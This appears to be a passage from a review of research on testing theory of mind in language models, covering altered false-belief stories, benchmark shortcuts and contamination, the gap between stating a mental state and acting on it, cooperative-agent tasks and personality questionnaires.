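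Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, answered the same month. He took one story of each kind and altered it in four ways. The contents story comes to this:

> A bag holds popcorn and no chocolate, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She can't see into it. She reads the label.
>
> Sam believes that the bag is full of … (Correct answer: chocolate.)

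GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent as the next word. It gave "popcorn" 100 per cent when asked what Sam would see on opening the bag, so its first answer was not simply a mistake about what the bag contained. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic, added that one can see what is inside, and removed the sentence saying that Sam cannot see inside. Sam still reads the label, but she can now see that it is wrong, so the correct answer becomes "popcorn". GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95 per cent. The other changes to the story had similar results.

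| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

In the transfer story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket, even when both containers were transparent. When Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, the model assigned "basket" a probability of 99 per cent.

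Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred simple products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say that it has mastered 99 per cent of multiplication. It more likely memorised answers. The comparison is persuasive only if the model fails because it lacks the ability, and not because of something else in the altered question.

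Some of Ullman's items are open to doubt on this point. If Sam cannot read, she has no idea what is in the bag, yet the sentence the model has to finish requires a noun, and "no idea" does not fit. His transparent cat story also keeps a line saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader might take to mean that he has not spotted the cat. (Ullman reports that the error remained when he added that John looks carefully around the room.)

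A correction in Ullman's paper shows that formatting can change a model's answer. Ullman also had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence saying that Sam is delighted with the transparent bag because she loves eating something. An earlier version of the paper reported that the model wrongly chose chocolate here too, but this depended on an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model favoured popcorn by 58 per cent to 36. The effect of the extra space is construct-irrelevant variance, since spacing has nothing to do with Sam's beliefs. Results from one wording of one story therefore support few conclusions.

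Kosinski made a related point, quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had used two of the 40 tasks and written eight new scenarios. The version of Kosinski's study published in the journal *PNAS* in 2024 used a stricter rule, which counted a task as solved only if the model also correctly answered matched stories in which the character's belief was true. Under that rule, GPT-4, the best of 11 models, solved 75 per cent of the tasks. Kosinski compared this result with the performance of six-year-olds.

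Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) had already reported a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its owner's hints. They applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's 40 stories and added true-belief versions of the stories about labels, for 183 examples in all. GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on the original transfer stories, 83.3 per cent when somebody told the character about the move, and 68.8 per cent on questions about the person who did the moving. It scored zero both when the containers were transparent and when the object sat on the containers instead of in them.

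An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7 per cent with transparent containers and 71.4 per cent with objects on top. Getting worse at these stories is more consistent with learning the standard plot more thoroughly than with gaining theory of mind. Shapira and colleagues suggest that writers rarely record that somebody knows something obvious, so models learn to predict the surprising version. Training to be helpful may also lead models to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that Sam has no reason to trust. The percentages are rough because the four kinds of altered transfer story average only about 13 examples each, but a fall to zero is too large to be explained by the small sample.

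### Why a transparent container causes trouble

The failures do not show which step of the problem the model gets wrong, so Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, spelled out one inference at a time. They used 14 of the transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues' set. In each, a character reads a false label on a container of, say, ice cream, and the model has to work out from her delight which food she loves. They sampled 20 answers for each version of each story.

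| Version of the story | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| … and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| … and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| … and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Replacing "transparent" with a clearer word made no difference, so vocabulary was probably not the problem. GPT-4 did much better once the story stated that the character recognised what she was looking at. The version about recognising the label helped very little, and it is a good control because it is equally long and mentions the same mental act. Even with the most helpful sentence, GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

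Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, and that it was missing the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. This seems right, but psychologists usually count working out what somebody knows from what they can see as part of theory of mind. Adding a statement that the character recognises the ice cream means the model no longer has to make that inference. The experiment therefore locates the failure well, but whether it counts as a failure of theory of mind depends on the definition.

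Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, raise a more general objection. Altered items are usually more complicated than the originals, so a model may fail because it cannot handle the physics of transparent plastic or keep track of a longer story. Child psychologists have had the same argument for decades, since some young children who fail a standard false-belief task succeed on a simpler one. The wording can also mislead. One of Shapira and colleagues' stories describes a hard drive as "confusingly" labelled before the boss tells an engineer to ignore the label. A reader may take the word as a hint that someone will end up confused, whereas children watching a puppet show get no such hints.

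Ullman assumed that people would find the changes trivial. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues tested people as well as models. The two did about equally well on the standard tests. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) puts the average at 88.2 per cent for the best model and 89.2 per cent for people. Hu and colleagues report that people did worse on altered stories than on the originals, but models did significantly worse than people.

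Both findings matter for interpreting a drop in a model's score. Suppose people fall from 95 to 80 per cent when the stories change and a model falls from 95 to 20. The 15-point drop among people suggests that the new stories are harder for anyone, but the other 60 points of the model's drop need a different explanation. Without the human figures, a critic would attribute all 75 points to the model. A firm that wants to use a model where mistakes could hurt people has less reason to allow for the harder stories, since its users will also meet complicated situations.

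### Patterns that only a machine would exploit

Altering items by hand works best when someone already suspects a particular shortcut. Models may also rely on patterns that people would never notice, such as a correct option that repeats more words from the question than the wrong ones do. Soubki and Rambow call checks for such patterns "machine validation". They surveyed 16 studies published since 2020 that presented theory-of-mind datasets. Almost all had checked their items for problems that people could spot, but fewer than half had looked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. None of the studies that looked for such patterns found a model that outperformed people.

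While writing a test, researchers can add irrelevant sentences, reword the same question several ways, or include questions that the story doesn't answer. Afterwards, they can count how often particular words appear with the correct answer. Soubki and Rambow particularly recommend training a small, old model on part of the dataset and testing it on the rest. If this model, which nobody credits with social understanding, gets nearly everything right, the answers probably follow some simple pattern. For example, if every character in the dataset is unaware of something, the model only has to learn to answer "no" when asked whether the character knows it.

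Soubki and Rambow tried this with BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base, each with at most about 250 million parameters. For datasets without an official division into training and test items, they split the items into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The small models averaged 96.6 to 100 per cent accuracy on the three kinds of question in SimpleToM and above 92 per cent on both versions of BigToM. Larger models had also done very well on these two datasets. On FANToM and Common-ToM, where larger models had struggled, the small ones averaged only 49 to 66 per cent.

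These results show that SimpleToM and BigToM contain patterns a small model can learn from the answers. They do not show that larger models used those patterns, since most of those models answered the questions without training on the dataset. Soubki and Rambow admit that the datasets may simply be easier. They also chose the four datasets somewhat arbitrarily.

The survey's main finding should be read with similar caution. A researcher who takes care to remove shortcuts may also write harder stories, so either the missing shortcuts or the harder stories could explain the lack of superhuman scores in the checked datasets. Sixteen studies are too few to separate the two explanations, and for several of them Soubki and Rambow had to guess how people would score. They also list ToMBench among the datasets on which no model beat people on any reported measure, but *ToMBench* (2024) reports that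 GPT-4 outperformed people on its false-belief task, although it scored lower than they did overall (75.3 per cent against 86.1). The case for running these checks doesn't depend on how ToMBench is classified, and training a small model takes only a few hours.

### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Another way to guard against shortcuts is to test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, even if they differ from people's. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a theory of mind as a single account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Someone who has such an account should apply it systematically, carry it over to new situations, and use it both to predict and to explain people's actions.

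In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has a belief about whether each container holds apples, oranges or both, and he likes one or both of the fruits. The model has to predict which container he will open. Jason can have nine combinations of beliefs and three of desires, and each pairing of the two appears with nine combinations of actual contents, for 243 questions. The actual contents should not affect the prediction, because Jason cannot see them.

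Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the box doesn't. This is true in four of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a model that always answered "box" would be right about 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's answers were closer to those of a formula that weighs beliefs, desires and effort together than to those of a rule that always picks the nearer container. On this first test, GPT-4o seemed to reason roughly as a person would.

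The second setting, MovieWorld, places the character at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking, but the logical structure is the same. Every question in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other, so a model with one general account of behaviour should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions of the character's actions correlated at only 0.48 across the two settings. When Muchovej and colleagues gave it an action and asked what the character believed or liked, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for likes.

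The final test compares predictions with explanations inside a single setting. If one account produces both, Bayes' rule ties them together:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

The left side is the probability of a belief, given what Jason did and what he likes. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose Jason likes only apples and, before his action is observed, is equally likely to believe that they are in the basket or in the box. The model predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he believes the apples are there and 0.1 if he believes they are in the box. Given that he walked to the basket, the model should assign a probability of 0.9 to his believing the apples are there.

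Muchovej and colleagues calculated what GPT-4o's own predictions implied in this way and compared the result with its answers to direct questions about Jason's mind. They also ran a more lenient check, which required only that the beliefs or desires GPT-4o inferred from an action would lead it to predict that action. They expected near-perfect agreement, but GPT-4o fell short of it in both settings, even on the lenient check.

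This is better evidence than one more failed puzzle, because it does not rely on the assumption that a model must think as people do. The paper still claims too much when it describes GPT-4o's predictions and explanations as "unrelated", since they can agree imperfectly and still be related. It reports no human scores for the two settings, so readers cannot tell how far short of perfect people would fall. A long wait for a film may also deter someone more or less than a walk of 50 steps, which would lower the correlation even if both answers came from the same reasoning. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, but they tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

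### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching their computations, which leads to three claims about theory of mind in language models. The weakest is that a model attributes the same mental states as people do when it reads about the same actions. A stronger claim is that it infers those states by the same computation. The strongest adds that this computation works like a theory, using a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour to infer what somebody thinks from what they do. Psychologists have not settled whether people work this way. People may instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states.

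Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly support the weakest claim, while those that deny it mostly use altered items to challenge the stronger ones. Altered items still only allow a comparison of answers. If most people recognise that someone who can see into a bag is not fooled by its label, and GPT-4 does not, then GPT-4 fails to match people's behaviour on a wider set of stories. Its failures also give some reason to doubt that it uses the same computation as people. Success on the wider set would be weaker evidence about the computation, because a large enough table of memorised products could pass any multiplication test limited to the products it contains.

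This lets Ullman escape Kosinski's dilemma. A test can measure theory of mind in children, who have read very little, and still mislead when given to a model that has seen many similar stories. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* that people can also solve many theory-of-mind tests by pattern recognition or learned association. They cite a review of 220 measures for children, only about a fifth of which came with any information on reliability or validity.

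How an assistant works out its answers matters to a company choosing one, even when the answers match those expected, because the company's tests will cover only a fraction of the situations users bring. If the assistant infers what people believe from a general account of behaviour, there is more reason to expect it to handle a situation that nobody tested.

### Old items and new models

Test items can get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. The Sally story and similar stories have been in print for decades, and *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that GPT-4's training data probably included the older theory-of-mind datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks. Shapira and colleagues found that the best models tended to score higher on older datasets, but they caution that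 this could also be because researchers write harder tests as models improve.

Published failures can also enter the training data. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for when a company updates its model on the examples that exposed a weakness, so that the model passes them without handling other cases any differently. In 2023, Ullman declined to supply a large set of altered stories, partly because a model could learn from them, and he apologised in a footnote to future researchers for publishing even a few.

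Together these problems make a well-known item nearly worthless as evidence of the ability it is meant to test. If a model passes the original popcorn story, it may be remembering the answer. If it fails the transparent version, the original may have appeared so often in its training data that it gives the familiar answer, even though it could solve an unfamiliar story with the same structure. If a later model passes the transparent version, it may have learned that answer too, so an improvement from one year to the next may reflect only what the company added to the training data.

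Nobody appears to have published results for models released in 2025 or 2026 on items altered in the way Ullman altered them. The scores of 0 and 20 per cent come from 2023 versions of GPT-4, so they are not evidence about current systems. GPT-5.1 may still have a related weakness. It did poorly on the CogToM task about seeing and knowing, which requires much the same inference that GPT-4 missed when the container was transparent, although the task's format may have lowered the score.

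To find out which of the early failures persist, researchers would need to write new stories in pairs, each with an original and a reversed version, and keep them unpublished. They would also need to test people on both versions and add step-by-step variants like those Pi and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues recommend running such tests on open models, because a company can change a closed model between tests.

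## Experiments that separate recognising a mental state from using it

A model could pass the original and reversed versions of every false-belief story and still not use other people's mental states to decide how to act. To pass, it only has to state what somebody thinks or will do, without acting on the answer. Some researchers have therefore tested separately whether models recognise a mental state and whether they use it.

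The simplest items come from *SimpleToM* (2024), a benchmark of 1,147 two-sentence stories about a character who lacks some piece of information. One item comes to this:

> A can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf and carries it to the till.
>
> Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (Correct answer: no.)
>
> Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Correct answer: pay.)
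>
> Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Correct answer: yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that shoppers can't see into a closed can. Asking what Mary knows tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to state correctly what another person believes, wants or feels. Asking what she will do, or whether her behaviour was reasonable, tests applied theory of mind, the ability to use that mental state to predict or judge what she does.

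Neither kind of question requires the model to do anything for Mary. A test of functional theory of mind would, because it measures whether a model adapts its actions to what it predicts about a partner. For example, if a model ran the shop's self-checkout and had a record of the mould, the test would be whether it warned Mary before she paid.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "functional theory of mind" in *Position* and contrasted it with "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict others' actions, beliefs and emotions. Literal theory of mind therefore includes two of the questions about Mary.

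| Step | Example | Term used here | Riemer and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a mental state | Mary doesn't know about the mould | Explicit | Literal |
| Predicting behaviour from it | She will pay | Applied | Literal |
| Judging behaviour in light of it | Paying was reasonable | Applied | None |
| Adapting one's own action to it | Warn her before she pays | Functional | Functional |

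### An average that describes none of its parts

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three open models on SimpleToM and reported accuracy separately for each question. The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable | Average |
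|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 | 57.6 |

Llama almost always recognised that the character was unaware (99.4%), but it scored only 28.9% and 26.2% on the other two questions. It usually predicted that people like Mary would report a problem they didn't know about. Its average across the three questions is 51.5%. Every question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and someone who saw only the average would conclude that Llama was guessing. The average also puts GPT-oss ahead of Llama, although GPT-oss called nearly every reasonable action unreasonable.

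A bias towards negative answers, unrelated to theory of mind, may explain part of this pattern. Because the character is always unaware, the correct answer is always "no" when the question is whether she knows and "reasonable" when it is whether she acted reasonably. A model that favours negative answers would score close to 100 per cent on the first question and close to zero on the second. GPT-oss's scores of 100 and 3.1 look very much like this. The bias can't explain Llama's poor predictions of behaviour, since the options there are two actions. Stories in which Mary can see the mould through a clear lid would help to separate the explanations, for the same reason that reversed false-belief stories do.

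The scoring method may also affect the results. Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the full wording of each option and counted the more probable option as its choice, instead of reading its written answer. Each extra word lowers that probability, so the method tends to favour shorter options. It also gives models no chance to reason in writing before they answer, although people now use many models that way, including GPT-oss.

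The other three benchmarks in the study show smaller gaps or none. On OpenToM, the difference between explicit and applied scores ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. Its "explicit" questions are about how a character feels about an action, while its "applied" questions are about, for example, whether a basket is less full from the character's perspective after somebody takes a scarf out of it. Answering the basket question is closer to stating a belief than to predicting what the character will do. SimpleToM is the only one of the four benchmarks that has matched questions about recognition, behaviour and judgment, so the claim of a large gap depends mostly on its results.

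### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", or it may have the relevant knowledge but not reliably apply it in normal use. Fixing the first problem would mean giving the model a new ability, while fixing the second would mean getting it to use an existing ability more reliably.

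To investigate, they gave the models several kinds of help. The simplest, which comes from the original SimpleToM study, is a reminder. The researcher asks whether Mary knows about the mould, then places that question and the model's own answer above the question about what she will do. Another kind of help is a worked example, in which the model sees a similar story with a question about behaviour and the correct answer. Saxena and colleagues also briefly trained a small set of added parameters on the worked example, and reset them before the next item. Llama's scores changed as follows:

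| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 |
| Worked example | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 | 59.8 |
| Reminder and brief training | 99.8 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 67.7 |

The result with the reminder is the most interesting, because the reminder only repeats the answer the model has just given. Llama's much higher score with its own answer in view is some evidence that it had not been using information it already had. However, 63.2 is not a high score when guessing gives 50, and 21 points of the 34-point improvement only bring Llama up to chance. Stopping Llama from favouring the wrong action would be enough to produce those 21 points, without any reasoning about Mary.

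The worked example raised Llama's average by eight points but nearly halved its score for judgment. Qwen showed the same pattern: its score for behaviour prediction rose from 50.7 to 60.5 per cent, while its score for judgment fell from 74.0 to 45.4. GPT-oss improved on both. The example may have taught the models a pattern of answers, since it always showed a character carrying on as if nothing were wrong. Examples from unrelated kinds of story also helped GPT-oss, but Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out an effect of the models' existing preference for certain answers.

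Help had less effect on questions about beliefs that change over time. DynToM, a 2025 benchmark, follows two characters through five scenes and asks, among other things, how a character's belief changes between scenes. In one story a business analyst becomes suspicious of some hotel guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later starts to suspect a member of staff. Questions have seven or eight options, so guessing gives about 14 per cent. Worked examples raised Llama's accuracy on the questions about change from 15.9 to 26.8 per cent. Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a table of the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. Even then, overall accuracy was 42.2 per cent for Qwen, 22.0 for Llama and 14.5 for GPT-oss. The models evidently had trouble working out how mental states changed even when they were told what those states were.

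The effect of such help on a score doesn't settle which explanation is right. If the score improves, the help may have supplied part of the missing reasoning. If it doesn't, another kind of help might still improve it. For example, the brief training left Qwen's score on Hi-ToM, a test of beliefs about other people's beliefs, unchanged at 40.7 per cent, but worked examples raised it to 60.6 per cent.

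### Larger and newer models

The gap on SimpleToM also appeared in larger models. According to Saxena and colleagues, the original study found that the leading models of its time scored above 95 per cent on what characters know, but below 50 on predicting behaviour and below 25 on judgment. These models improved much more with help. A reminder alone raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour prediction from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent. *Applying theory of mind*, published by Ai2, the research institute behind SimpleToM, reports that a reminder combined with instructions to reason step by step raised that score to 93.5 and the judgment score from 15.3 to 94.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1 per cent with the same help.

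This is stronger evidence of unused competence than the results for Llama, because the scores end up near the maximum instead of just above chance. It also shows that a fixed preference for answering "not reasonable" cannot fully explain GPT-4o's judgment score of 15 per cent. But a company cannot count on its users to supply these hints. Ai2 describes them as "seemingly obvious", and a shopper who doesn't know about the mould will not tell the self-checkout that she is unaware of it.

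Nobody appears to have published SimpleToM scores for the leading models of 2026. Many of them reason at length before answering, which is roughly what the instructions asked GPT-4o to do, so they may well score much higher without such instructions. Saxena and colleagues measured the gap in small open models that answered immediately, and they leave open whether it persists in larger ones.

Two tests of newer models bear on the question less directly. *DialToM* (2026) gives a model a profile of a speaker's mental state and asks it to forecast how the conversation will continue. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to compare 50 pairs of reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's traces scored higher for checking the chosen answer against the whole profile. Five of GPT-5's traces made no use of the profile and contained unrelated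 content. Some recent models still seem to ignore a mental state at times, even when it is given to them explicitly, although a trace is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) tested how well 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict people's responses in behavioural studies. On three tasks about individuals, the best accuracies were 32.4, 43.1 and 49.0 per cent. The best models also won 17 per cent of their sessions of the Beauty Contest, a game in which players pick a number and try to come closest to some fraction of the group's average. Whether that is a good result depends on the number of players, since 17 per cent would be poor against one opponent and good against nine. No model could predict every individual perfectly, because people in the same position often choose differently. Even so, the results suggest that models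 still need to get better at predicting people, as well as at acting on their predictions.

### Predicting a partner's move and then ignoring it

Riemer and colleagues studied action directly by having models play simple games. In the simplest, a model plays Rock, Paper, Scissors for 100 rounds against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the model should soon notice and play paper for the rest of the game. Riemer and colleagues measured how far it fell short of this by its regret:

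regret per round = (best possible total payoff − payoff actually earned) / number of rounds

A model that always plays the best reply has a regret of 0, and one that chooses at random has a regret of about 1. The researchers separately asked the model to predict its partner's next move and calculated the regret it would have had by playing the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
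|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Mixtral correctly predicted nearly every move but earned only about 0.46 points a round, although acting on its predictions would have earned it 0.95. Llama-2 played almost at random, which is the safest strategy against an unknown, clever opponent but makes no sense against one who has played rock fifty times in a row. The learning program keeps a table of past moves and payoffs and contains no language model.

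These results show that a good prediction score does not guarantee good play, but they are weaker evidence that Mixtral has one kind of theory of mind without the other. After a long run of "rock", a language model can predict "rock" just by continuing the text, without considering the partner. Mixtral's accuracy also depended heavily on the format. It fell to 59.6 per cent when Riemer and colleagues posed the prediction as a question, and to 33.5 per cent, about what guessing among three moves would give, when they asked the model to reason first. They attribute the earlier, higher figure to a format that closely resembles the model's original training in predicting text.

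Riemer and colleagues then made the task easier by telling a newer model, Llama-3 70B, which move its partner was about to make. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the instructions emphasised maximising its reward. When they also removed the table of payoffs from the prompt, regret fell to 0.103. Results were similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In that game, removing either the payoffs or the record of past rounds reduced regret from 0.767 to less than 0.25. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty reasoning over long prompts. Because the model had been told its partner's move, it had nothing left to infer about the partner, so its remaining mistakes are hard to describe as failures of theory of mind.

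DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason in writing from a larger model's output, had the opposite problem. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was only 0.074, but it predicted just 63.7 per cent of its partner's moves. This may be because a player can keep choosing paper as long as it wins, without thinking about the partner. The model's regret rose to 0.906 against a partner whose moves responded to its own. Good results with a very predictable partner may therefore be weak evidence of how a model adapts to people, who react to what it does.

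Riemer and colleagues call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because they measure only prediction. They concede that prediction can be enough when a person makes the decisions and only wants the model's insight into someone else. For example, a negotiator can ask a model what the other side probably believes without needing it to negotiate. The criticism applies to benchmarks that people use to decide whether a model is ready to act by itself.

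### Working with partners who know different things

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks that come closer to ordinary cooperation. They take place in a simulated three-dimensional house, and most are for teams of two or three agents. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach the cabinet. To succeed, the first agent has to realise that its partner lacks this information and send it in time.

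A task counts as solved if everything is in the right state at the end. The researchers then ask each agent about the others' knowledge, for instance what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. They call these questions "literal", but unlike Riemer and colleagues' test, the questions cover only what other agents know, not what those agents will do. Seven models attempted each task three times. The main result is that, on a set of hard tasks, no model solved any task in all three attempts, while the models answered an average of 45.0 per cent of these questions correctly.

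That comparison exaggerates the gap, because solving a task three times out of three is a much stricter test than answering a question once. The models solved about 5 per cent of the hard tasks on average when measured by single attempts, and answered about 16 per cent of the questions correctly when all three attempts had to be correct. The gap is still large on either measure, but it disappears on the standard tasks. The table gives single-attempt results for the four models that completed all their runs.

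| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks solved | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Both Gemini models did better at acting than at reporting what their partners knew, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. Averaged over all seven models, the two scores on standard tasks are almost identical, at about 19 per cent. (The other three models had missing runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures.)

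The way the researchers made the hard tasks partly explains the difference. An AI system wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and current models had failed 90 per cent of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. This steers the hard set towards tasks that models fail to solve, but not towards questions that they answer wrongly. Models answered more of the questions correctly on the hard set, so those questions were probably easier. The zero shows that the team found tasks that current models can't do reliably, but it doesn't measure how often models fail to use what they know in ordinary cooperation.

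As a useful control, the researchers accepted a task only if agents could solve it when each had all the private information. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks would have been physically impossible. The failures are therefore unlikely to come mainly from impossible instructions or blocked doors. However, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that, for weaker models, they still need to separate skill at moving and handling objects from skill at coordinating.

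They also examined 40 failures and judged that 37 were breakdowns in managing who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet was right only after they had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter. These examples resemble the assistant that knows somebody has moved its user's slides but lets her look in the old folder.

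### A lack of theory of mind or a lack of planning

The agent that sent its message too late may never have considered that its partners needed the information, or it may have known this and managed its few messages badly. Only the first is clearly a failure of theory of mind. The second is a planning failure, which could just as easily spoil a task the agent does alone. Researchers cannot always distinguish the two by auditing what agents did.

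*ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures in teams of AI agents, warns that some coordination failures have other causes, such as communication protocols, tool use or system design. It also cites evidence that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when helping has no downside for them. Such an agent might understand its partner's needs and plan competently but have little tendency to help.

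One way to separate planning from theory of mind is to tell the model what its partner thinks and see whether it then acts well. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) did this with MindGames, a persuasion game in which the player has to win over another agent by choosing which facts to disclose. In one condition the player already knows the agent's mental states, and in the other it has to find them out through conversation. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than people when it knew the mental states, but worse than people when it had to discover them. Its difficulty was therefore in finding out what the other agent wanted, rather than in choosing what to disclose. In Riemer and colleagues' games, Llama-3 had trouble with the choice itself, and still chose badly after learning its partner's move. "Poor functional theory of mind" would describe both models, though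 they failed at different steps and would need different improvements.

Success at persuasion is also ambiguous evidence of theory of mind. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), found that people again beat a newer model, o3, in the controlled version where the player had to discover the other agent's mental states. In two more realistic experiments, however, o3 was at least as good as people at persuasion, including with human targets, even though it appealed to the targets' mental states less often than people did and disclosed more information. Judging theory of mind by results alone would therefore credit o3 with an ability that the controlled test suggests it lacks.

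How much this distinction matters depends on the claim. A shop that wants its self-checkout to warn Mary needs to know how often it fails to, whatever the cause. Someone who claims that the model lacks theory of mind has to rule out poor planning first. A fairly direct test would give a model the same decision in three forms: with the partner's belief stated, with the belief left for the model to infer, and with the partner replaced by a machine that follows a known rule. A model that fails only when it has to infer the belief probably has trouble with theory of mind. One that also fails with the machine has a more general problem, which further training on stories about Mary is unlikely to fix.

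## Comparisons of what models say with what they do

A model that can state what someone else believes may not act on that knowledge, and a model that describes itself as cautious may still give reckless advice. Researchers test whether self-descriptions predict behaviour by comparing a model's questionnaire answers with what it does in a separate task. This tests the questionnaire's predictive validity.

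### The case for questionnaires

Questionnaires take little work to run and repeat, because psychologists have already written the items and tried them on people, and no one has to read and rate long replies. Many models also answer consistently, so they at least appear to have stable traits.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, make a detailed case for using personality inventories to test language models. They gave 18 models, including GPT-4o, a 300-item and a 44-item inventory of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To calculate correlations, they needed many sets of answers from each model, so they created 1,250 versions of the prompt by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as one about liking to remodel homes, with five wordings of the instruction and five of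 the answer scale.

GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. That was 0.48 higher than the average correlation between different traits, so the scores met the researchers' standards for convergent and discriminant validity. Models not trained to follow instructions failed these checks. The average same-trait correlation was zero for Llama 2 70B and 0.82 for its chat version. In the larger instruction-trained models, agreeableness scores also fell as aggression scores rose, as they do in people.

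However, the aggression scores came from another questionnaire, as did all 11 outside measures. The correlations therefore show that a model's self-descriptions agree with one another, but not that they predict anything else. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that telling a model to adopt a personality changes the social media posts it writes, so a prompt can influence both questionnaire answers and other text. But the correlations compare versions of a single model under different prompts. Someone choosing between models would want to know whether a model with a high extraversion score is more outgoing in conversation than a different model with a low one, and the correlations do not show this.

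### Whether the answers fit the human traits

People who agree that they are talkative usually also agree that they are outgoing and disagree that they are quiet. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items whose answers vary together, typically finds about five groups, which correspond to the Big Five.

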